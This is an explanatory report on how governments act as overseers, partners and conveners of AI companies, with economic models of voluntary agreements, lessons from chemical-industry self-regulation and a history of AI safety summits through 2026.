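# Government roles in AI safety: overseeing, partnering with and convening AI companies

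## The three roles and how governments came to hold them

AI safety is the work of understanding, preventing and reducing the harm AI can cause, whether people intend it or not. A few private companies build the most capable AI systems and know far more about them than governments do. Governments that want these systems to be safe therefore have to deal with the companies, and since 2023 they have done so as overseers, partners and conveners.

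An *overseer* is a government that can demand information from AI companies, set requirements and penalise breaches. A *partner* works with the companies by agreement, for example by testing their models, and cannot compel them. A *convener* brings companies, states and experts together to agree on statements, commitments or shared work.

The three roles give a government different options when a company refuses a request. Suppose officials ask to examine a new model a month before it goes on sale, and the company declines. An overseer can order the company to comply and fine it if it does not. A partner can ask again, test the model after release like any other customer, or tell the public about the refusal. A convener has even less leverage. A company that skips its meeting or declines to sign its statement usually faces nothing worse than embarrassment.

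One government can hold all three roles at once, often through different offices. A testing institute may have no powers, while the trade ministry can stop a product from shipping. The refusal test therefore works best when applied to a specific request from a specific office.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, calls the term "contested" and uses it for the cutting edge of the field. It also allows for narrow systems, which perform one specific task, if their potential for harm is high. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that agencies set through a classified process.

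A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Other laws, such as those against misleading customers, may still apply. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set the model for later commitments by promising, among other things, to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts.

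An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory power. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. In 2024, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia joined Britain as founding members of an international network of these institutes, according to an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes.

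*Pre-deployment testing* is when people outside a company test its model before release. The company gives the testers access to the model, and they try, for instance, to make it help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon, or to get round the safeguards against such help. They report what they find, and the company decides what to fix and when to release the model. British officials gave two reasons for wanting outside testers. Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. The officials also said that some questions touch on national security, and that only governments have the secret knowledge needed to ask them properly.

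### How governments describe their own role

In Britain's founding paper for AISI, the department promised "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems" but set explicit limits on the institute's role. The institute "is not a regulator". Its tests would not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The paper's definition of an evaluation also excludes a pass or fail mark.

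There was a technical reason for this modesty. The department conceded that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or show that its safeguards work, so the tests could not have justified a certificate. A certificate would probably also have shifted some of the blame for a later disaster from the company to the state. Without certification, ministers can answer to Parliament for how well the institute tests and how honestly it reports, but no official answers for the decision to release a model that tested badly.

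Access to the models also depended on the companies' goodwill. The leading companies had pledged to give "priority access" to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the body that became AISI, but the department wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. It also hoped to develop processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings. All these arrangements are forms of partnership, but the paper also gives the institute a convening role. The institute was to house the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI safety and act as a "trusted intermediary" between firms that cannot share information directly because of competition law and trade secrets.

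The institute's name has since changed, with little effect on its powers. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore seeking investment in British growth from a company whose models its institute tests.

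The AI Security Institute now describes itself on its website as a research organisation that tests leading systems before and after launch. It says close collaboration with companies allows it to "support their safety-related decisions". The companies still make those decisions themselves, and CEPA's article, which is full of praise for the institute, acknowledges that the institute cannot impose anything on the companies.

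The way American governments describe their role has changed more sharply. In July 2023 the Biden administration acted as convener. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the president was "convening" the seven companies and had "secured" their promises. In the same fact sheet, the administration announced a forthcoming executive order and said it "will pursue bipartisan legislation". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) followed on 30 October. In it, President Biden undertook to promote "careful oversight" of the technology and asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses.

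Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, as Axios recounted in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) declared that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

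The renamed body would still act as a partner to developers, making voluntary agreements with them and testing their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But the Commerce Department also made it "industry's primary point of contact" in government and told it to defend American developers abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Britain's founding paper for AISI included no such task.

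CAISI's name changed again, to CAISSI, after an order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. Its duties, as listed in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are almost word for word those of 2025, apart from the changed abbreviation. Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), and NIST's own page still carries news under the name CAISI.

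By then the administration had partly returned to involvement in model releases, though it kept the language of partnership. The June 2026 order encourages companies to give the government access to models 30 days before release. It also forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance, according to Defense One (2026). JURIST reported in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* that the White House presented this as working "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to what officials called Biden's top-down approach.

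In the same month, however, the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced them out of public use. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the step unprecedented. A government that described itself as a partner had used compulsion. When OpenAI released a model that summer, the White House stated that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. The disclaimer resembles Britain's, but AISI has no power to withdraw a model, and Washington had just used such a power. Axios' *AI+ Government* judged that, after what happened to Fable, companies needed to keep the government happy even though the order described its provisions as voluntary.

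In September 2026, Vance gave the clearest statement of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that on the 14th he asked why leading AI companies wanted the government to regulate them. He had not ruled out regulation, since in the same remarks he called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the 29th he championed the administration's preference.

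That day Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

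The signatories added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The White House had said in 2023 that it would seek legislation, but in 2026 it said only that legislation might make sense one day. Companies are only morally bound by the accord, so the government has nothing to enforce if one of them drops its auditor. Under the accord, the US government is a convener.

The European Union chose to legislate, and its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places binding duties, backed by fines, on the developers of general-purpose models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the lead-up to this choice. As early as 2018, the EU's plan for AI called for a regulatory framework with effective safeguards for fundamental rights, while British committees were recommending voluntary codes and further study.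 Britain later declined to regulate the development of frontier AI as well as its use. The government elected in 2024 promised to close that gap but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

### Two meanings of leadership

Governments often claim "leadership" in AI safety. This can mean that a government gets other countries to attend a summit, sign a declaration or copy an institution, or that it gets companies to do something about safety that they would not otherwise have done. A list of signatories is evidence of leadership among countries but offers little evidence of influence over companies.

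Britain has mostly sought to lead other countries. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain convene other countries on the ethics of AI and hold a summit in London by the end of 2019. The summit was held four years later than proposed, at Bletchley Park, and produced a declaration that both the US and China signed. In January 2025 Kyle was still writing of Britain's "particular responsibility to provide global leadership". Ritchie and colleagues are more doubtful about what this can achieve, pointing out that Britain lacks the US's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

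Whatever influence Britain has over the companies comes from being useful to them. According to CEPA's article, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before release. If that is right, it is one case of leadership of the second kind, exercised with the company's consent. The article's praise for the arrangement should be discounted somewhat, because its author holds a policy fellowship that carries Google's name and Google's AI laboratory works with the institute.

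The US is in the opposite position. Most of the leading companies are American, and the government can act on them directly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. It is less clear whether the September accord changed what the companies do, since Rugaber and colleagues noted that they were already taking some of its steps or had promised them before. Abroad, CAISSI's stated aim is American "dominance" of international standards, which would mean leading other countries but has little to do with safety. China's vice premier said at the Paris summit that Beijing also wanted to help set global rules for AI (Fortune, 2025).

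Trump himself generally uses the word in another sense, to mean being ahead in building the technology. Being ahead can make a government less willing to convene others. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and within days Trump explained why he had not wanted to go further: "because we’re leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

### Dates, July 2023 to December 2026

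- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and founds AISI.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **November 2024:** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's order.
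- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **14 February 2025:** Britain renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with strong hacking capabilities.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 2026:** US export controls force Fable and Mythos off public access.
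- **August 2026:** The US government reportedly completes its voluntary framework for covered frontier models, unpublished.
- **September 2026:** The US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents.
- **September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to replace "AI" with "SI".
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and executives of six companies sign the voluntary accord.
- **By December 2026:** CAISI has become CAISSI.

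## Choosing a role: legal power, information and the threat of law

Governments rarely have a free choice among the three roles, because much depends on the laws already in force, the staff a ministry can hire and how much the companies need official goodwill.

Overseeing takes the most preparation. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said an AI overseer would need the power to compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, to block the release of a model that looks too dangerous, and to take unsafe products off the market. The institute put the running costs of established safety regulators at more than £100 million a year, and thought regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing involved. Legislation is also slow. The EU called for a regulatory framework in 2018, and its AI Act entered into force six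 years later. Even with a law in place, an overseer can be left enforcing rules written for older models, or have no staff who can tell whether a company's answer is true.

A government can partner with AI companies without a statute and start within months, but it must have something to offer them. AISI lists among its advantages priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, more than £15 million for research grants and the backing of the prime minister's office. Skill may matter more than any of these. ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think tank's study of such institutes, reports anecdotally that some AI companies chose to work with AISI because it did the best work.

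The main weakness of a government acting as a partner is that companies can stop cooperating. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. By CEPA's account, OpenAI later fixed the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5, although AISI could not compel it to. The institute's conclusion that testing means little unless the authorities can also refuse approval was therefore too strong. Still, a government that relies on partnership has to expect cooperation to vary from year to year.

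Convening requires the least legal power and money. The host mainly needs enough standing that companies and other states find its invitation awkward to decline. The risk is that once the companies have signed something, ministers may feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in passing a law.

### What companies tell partners and overseers

Companies may tell an overseer less than they tell a partner, because an overseer can punish them and a partner does not. Suppose a company's engineers find, a month before release, that a new model is much better at breaking into computer networks than they expected. If they tell a partner, they get free expert help and perhaps some embarrassment. If they tell an overseer, they might be giving it evidence against their employer, so the company's lawyers will probably advise them to say no more than the law requires.

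An overseer can partly address this because it can also punish companies for staying silent. Heyes (1998), a review of environmental enforcement, describes economists' usual model, in which a company decides whether to obey a rule by weighing the cost of complying against the probability of getting caught and the penalty that would follow.

The same reasoning applies to disclosure. Suppose a company that reports a dangerous flaw pays a fine of $5 million. If it hides the flaw and the overseer finds out, it pays $40 million, but the chance of discovery is only 10 percent. Hiding the flaw costs $4 million on average, so a company that considers only money will hide it. The overseer can make reporting cheaper than hiding by waiving the fine for prompt reports, or by hiring enough inspectors to raise the chance of discovery to 25 percent, which raises the average cost of hiding to $10 million.

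An overseer can therefore recover some of the partner's advantage by punishing companies much less for problems they report than for problems they hide. It will still struggle to learn about things that no rule requires companies to report, such as an engineer's hunch or an odd result in an unfinished experiment. In a young field, this may be the most useful information.

### The enforcement pyramid

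The best-known attempt to combine the two roles is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. It presents enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement takes place, officials try to persuade companies to comply. If a company does not respond, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil penalty, then a criminal one. Near the top they suspend the company's licence, and at the peak they revoke it. Officials move back down the pyramid when the company starts to cooperate.

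Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works at the base of their enforcement pyramid because officials can escalate to sanctions. The prospect of escalation gives reluctant managers a reason to settle early. Starting with persuasion also lets managers who want to do the right thing comply without a fight, whereas punishing them first would lose their goodwill. Officials who can only persuade have no response when a manager refuses to comply.

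The moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the severe ones at the peak. If an agency can only close a company down, companies know it won't do so over a late report, so they can file late without consequence. American policy in 2026 is roughly like this. Under Executive Order 14409, no official can fine a company for sharing a model a week late, but the same administration could force two Anthropic models out of public use. Britain's AISI works only at the base of the pyramid.

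The pyramid works only if officials can distinguish real cooperation from a show of it. Otherwise they will ease off too soon. They also need time to escalate, which they have when a factory leaks a little every month. For a harm that happens once and cannot be undone, the regulator may need to start higher up the pyramid than a friendly conversation.

### Capture, and the case for staying close

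Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the theory its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry wants things that only the state can give, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors. Each company gains a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses a little. The companies therefore lobby hard, the public mostly does not notice, and politicians who need votes and money respond to the companies.

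In Stigler's account, an industry may well ask for regulation, which gives one possible answer to Vance's question about why leading AI companies wanted it. A licence that takes fifty lawyers to obtain keeps out small companies while only inconveniencing large ones. A more generous answer is that a company may want the law to make its rivals take precautions that it would otherwise take alone.

Capture can happen without lobbying or bribery. Officials who depend on a company for their data, and who may want to work there one day, can come to see its problems as the company does without meaning to. AI testers face this risk. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* reports fears that close ties with companies will undermine the impartiality of AI safety institutes, but notes that the institutes need good relations with the companies to examine their models at all.

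The reply to capture theory is that regulators need contact with AI companies, because officials learn what a model can do by using it and by talking to the people who built it. A regulator that avoids all contact will stay independent, but it will write rules about a technology it does not understand and will be easier to fool.

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted both sides of this argument. They thought that trust and capture grow in the same long relationships. Their remedy was to bring in a public interest group as a third party, with the same information as the regulator and the standing to act against the company if the regulator would not. In *Policing Pollution*, a study of the chemical industry for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Gunningham (1994) likewise preferred a tripartite approach over letting the industry police itself.

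The remedy is harder to apply to AI because test results often contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. An outside group needs to see those results to tell whether officials went easy on a company. A parliamentary committee or a national audit office with security clearance might be able to do part of this review. If nobody except the officials and the company can see the evidence, the case for close contact between them is much weaker.

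### How the threat of a law works

A government that cannot impose sanctions may still influence companies if they believe it could pass a law. The standard model of this threat is in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The model is about pollution, but its reasoning applies to any costly precaution.

*Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides from SRCC, a college in Delhi, describes a three-step game. A regulator offers a company an agreement. The company accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the legislature may pass a law.

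Call the cost of the voluntary measures V, the cost of complying with the law L, and the probability that the law passes after a refusal p. A company that accepts pays V. A company that refuses pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which comes to p × L on average. It therefore accepts if

V ≤ p × L.

A company will accept voluntary measures that cost no more than the probability of a law multiplied by that law's cost to the company. This assumes that the company cares only about average cost, expects the threat of a law to go away once it signs, and will do what it signed up to do.

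The regulator also has a minimum. It should refuse any agreement that benefits society less than the law's expected net benefit, which is p, the chance of a law, times the law's net benefit. Segerson and Miceli (1997) showed in a related working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that with a single company some agreement is always acceptable to both sides.

Suppose the company offers a fraction p of the protection that the law would require. If voluntary measures cost no more per unit of protection than legal ones, the company pays at most p × L. Society gets at least a fraction p of the benefit, because the first precautions usually do the most good. But when p is small, the company offers little protection, so the existence of an agreement between a government and a company is poor evidence that it achieves much.

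In a hypothetical case, a proposed law on model testing would cost a company $200 million. Officials ask the company to adopt a voluntary testing programme that costs $40 million.

- **If the company puts the chance of the law at 30 percent**, refusing costs it 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million on average. It accepts the programme.
- **If an election cuts the chance to 5 percent**, refusing costs it 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million on average. It declines the same programme.

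Suppose also that voluntary testing costs a quarter less than the same testing under the law, because the company can choose its own methods. Providing the law's full protection voluntarily would then cost $150 million. The company will provide up to 40 percent of that protection if the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, but less than 7 percent if the chance is 5 percent.

*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the probability that a law passes as depending on a political contest over it. In the example, the company might spend $5 million on lobbying and so cut that probability from 30 percent to 5. Refusing the agreement would then have an expected cost of $15 million, including the lobbying, so the company would no longer accept the $40 million programme.

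Signing can also weaken the threat of law. If ministers drop a bill because the companies have made promises, they remove the companies' reason to keep them. A government can guard against this by setting the consequences in advance. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) studies such a policy for farm pollution, in which a tax takes effect if voluntary measures miss a goal the government has already set. The 2026 accord does not set any such consequences.

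### Reputation

Some companies sign even when no law is expected, because customers, staff and investors value a good reputation. If R is the dollar value of the reputation a company gains by signing, the company will sign when V ≤ p × L + R. With a 5 percent chance of the $200 million law and a reputation gain of $15 million (again, invented figures), the company will sign a commitment that costs up to $25 million.

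Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* recounts that companies featured prominently in an advertisement about heavy polluters immediately approached the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and pledged to do better.

Outsiders notice a signature more easily than they notice what a company does afterwards. A company can gain most of R when it signs, and after that it risks exposure only if somebody is checking. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a broken promise, and the company would then face both the threat of law and damage to its reputation, the $25 million falls to $12.5 million.

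### Rivals who do not sign

Unlike a law, a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company can therefore hope that the others will do enough to prevent legislation.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, worked through the smallest case, in which two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will tax both companies if they miss the target. Under the tax, each would cut to 8 units and earn $64 after tax. If both sign up to the voluntary target, they share the cut and earn $96 each. If only one signs, it must cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 units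 and earns $100.

| | B signs | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| **A stays out** | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

If A expects B to sign, A does better by staying out. If A expects B to stay out, A does better by signing, since $84 beats $64. In the stable result, one company makes all the emissions cuts. The regulator still gets the full reduction, though at a higher total cost than under the tax.

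This result is more hopeful than Segerson and Miceli's finding that free-riding can make an agreement less likely, but it depends on the threat being certain and the target being modest. When Dawson and Segerson tightened the target to 12 units, a lone signatory earned $36, no more than under the tax, and neither company signing became an equally stable outcome.

The free rider's advantage could be larger in AI. A company that delays its model for a month of tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas the non-signing polluter in the example takes no business from the one that signed. A convener can help by getting all the serious competitors to sign at once, so that none has to go first.

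### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Economists have tested these ideas on older industries. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) notes that several scholars expect voluntary schemes to work best when backed by a strong threat. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is a useful example of a scheme without explicit sanctions.

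The chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 percent to 14 percent over the 1980s. The industry's trade body required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes included practices such as running a waste reduction programme, but companies set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. When King and Lenox examined the scheme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the trade body had not expelled any member for falling short.

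King and Lenox used emissions reports that American factories were legally required to file between 1987 and 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

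The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. Total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox thought some companies had joined to hide poor performance, because a shared badge makes it hard for the public to tell a careful company from a careless one.

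When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their models explained only a small part of the variation, and members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. The safest reading of these results is that the programme did not detectably speed up its members' progress on emissions.

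A later study covering a longer period found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to account for which companies choose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-member plants.

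A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, though a different method gave a much smaller cut of 0.66 per 100 plants. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from a slow release of toxic waste. Voluntary codes may work better where the company itself would suffer from a failure.

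The industry later added the checks it had lacked. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King credited it with introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and thought the changes had helped. Subsequent tests do not support that view. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification became compulsory for members in 2005 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant average effect on accidents either. These results are discouraging for the September 2026 accord. Its main safeguard is also an outside auditor, whose reports change little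 unless someone is willing to act on bad ones.

King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with nuclear power, where American operators police themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, since plant managers dealt mostly with a body of their own industry but everyone knew the commission was behind it.

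### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and they received certificates and good publicity. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. The agency called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat participants and non-participants alike (Innes and Sam 2008).

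The country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. But the count started in 1988, three years before the agency invited companies to take part, so companies got credit for cuts they had already made. GAO's *More Reliable Source Reduction Data Needed* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that most of the reductions could not readily be attributed to the programme.

In the EPA's full data, participating companies cut their releases by 41.8 percent between 1991 and 1995, against 30.4 percent for those that stayed out. But the two groups differed from the start, because large polluters were more likely to join. To address this, Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared plants within 197 participating companies. Releases fell by 46.3 percent at the 126 plants that had made their own commitment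 to the programme and by 42.8 percent at the 1,908 sister plants that had not. After adjusting for other differences between the plants, they found no significant effect of participation.

That comparison tests voluntary action with almost no incentive, because the parent company got the credit for a plant's pledge and the plant itself gained little publicity. It does not settle whether the programme led whole companies to cut emissions. Other economists have found that the programme did reduce emissions, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) wrote that the two sides argued with equal conviction.

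There is more agreement about why companies joined. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies and found that they had strong incentives to join: public recognition (R) and the chance to avoid future liabilities and the costs of mandatory rules (p × L). The programme had no penalties of its own, but companies faced the threat of penalties under other environmental laws.

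All these comparisons could miss the effect of a threatened law, because the law would apply to members and non-members alike. If fear of it made the whole industry cleaner, the two groups would show no difference even though the threat had worked. The studies are therefore good evidence that signing up achieved little by itself, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the threat.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

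The largest difference is measurement. Economists could study Responsible Care and 33/50 because a law already forced factories to report what they released, by chemical and by year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody can measure the danger an AI company creates in the same way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created any mechanism to monitor what companies did under the 2023 commitments. A government that wants voluntary AI promises to work probably needs compulsory reporting first, so it needs a little of the overseer's power even to be an effective partner.

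A distant law is also a weaker threat to an AI company than to a chemical manufacturer. A chemical plant runs for decades, so a law that takes effect in four years would still cover most of its working life. An AI company may replace its best model several times before then, so the law can seem irrelevant to its current products. The threat therefore has less influence than the law's headline cost suggests, unless officials can act quickly under powers they already hold.

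Another assumption of the model is that a company expects the law to hurt it. Some AI companies, however, have asked for regulation. Threatening a company with a law achieves nothing if the company expects that law to hold back its rivals more, though the threat may still work on the rivals. Before using a bill as leverage, officials need to ask which companies would lose from it.

AI is a better candidate than chemicals in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. Six signed the 2026 accord, while Responsible Care had well over a hundred members. Rees thought that small numbers had helped the nuclear operators, because a few companies can watch one another closely. But regulation had also reduced competition between those operators, whereas AI companies are racing. The gain from releasing first could exceed any of the invented sums above, and the worst harms may fall on people who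 never bought the product. A government may therefore have to threaten the release itself to change a company's mind.

### A decision table

The table matches common situations to the role a government might lead with. Most governments will need a second role in reserve, preferably assigned to a different office.

| Situation | Role to lead with | What it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
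| Officials do not yet know what to require, and companies will share their models | Partner | Skilled testers, computing, secure premises | Companies withdraw access, or officials grow too close to them |
| Officials know what to require, and a company has refused | Overseer | A statute, inspectors and penalties of several sizes | Companies disclose only what the law demands |
| The harm would be severe and hard to undo | Overseer, starting high on the pyramid | Power to delay or stop a release | Officials block a safe model, or lack the skill to judge |
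| Companies would take a precaution if their rivals did too | Convener | Every serious competitor in the room | One large company stays out and gains from it |
| A law is likely but some years away | Convener, then overseer | A measurable goal and a stated consequence for missing it | Ministers drop the law once companies have signed |
| A law is unlikely, and nobody can see whether companies keep their promises | Overseer for reporting only | A duty to disclose, with a fine for silence | Companies gain a good name for doing little |
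| A partner already has good access, and the government now wants sanctions | Partner and overseer in separate offices | A published rule on what testers must pass on | Companies stop confiding in the testers |

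## Convening governments and companies at a summit

Four governments have convened a global summit on AI. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-host. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. No treaty set up the series, and it has no permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the purpose, the guests and the text, so a government planning another summit can compare what earlier hosts gained and lost by their choices.

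| Summit | Main text and who backed it | Who held out | What continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of the governments present | A scientific report on AI safety; the British and American institutes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU; safety commitments from 16 companies | China, which attended | The network of AI safety institutes |
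| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, including China | The US and Britain | A foundation for public-interest AI; a reporting scheme for developers |
| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers | Several voluntary platforms; two company commitments |

### Purpose

Britain's narrow aim for the summit was to get other states to accept that the most capable models could do severe damage, and in the Bletchley Declaration they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also gave officials and companies a deadline, because they like to arrive with something to announce. In the days around it, Biden signed his executive order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute, Britain launched its own, and six leading companies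 published their safety policies at the British government's request. Some of this would have happened without the summit.

A broad purpose makes a summit easier to promote, because heads of government come more readily to an event about jobs and investment than to one about disasters, and the host can more easily justify the expense at home. India wanted to show its AI industry and give ordinary people a look at the technology. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by researchers from the American think tank Brookings who took part, reports that the senior official at India's technology ministry called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

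A small meeting with a fixed date is a good way to get agreement if ministers can say in a sentence what they want other governments or companies to agree to. If they can't, a larger event will still be useful for trade.

### The guest list

China was the most disputed invitee to Britain's summit. A statement about frontier AI would mean little without one of the two countries that lead in building it, but allied governments were unlikely to discuss weapons and intelligence in front of Chinese officials. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, publicly asked for the invitation to be withdrawn. Britain worked around the problem by splitting the event. China attended the first day and signed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies met without China and reached an understanding on testing models before release.

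A country invited to a summit may still barely take part. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese participation "was almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. A host that especially wants one delegation to attend should check that country's holidays before choosing dates.

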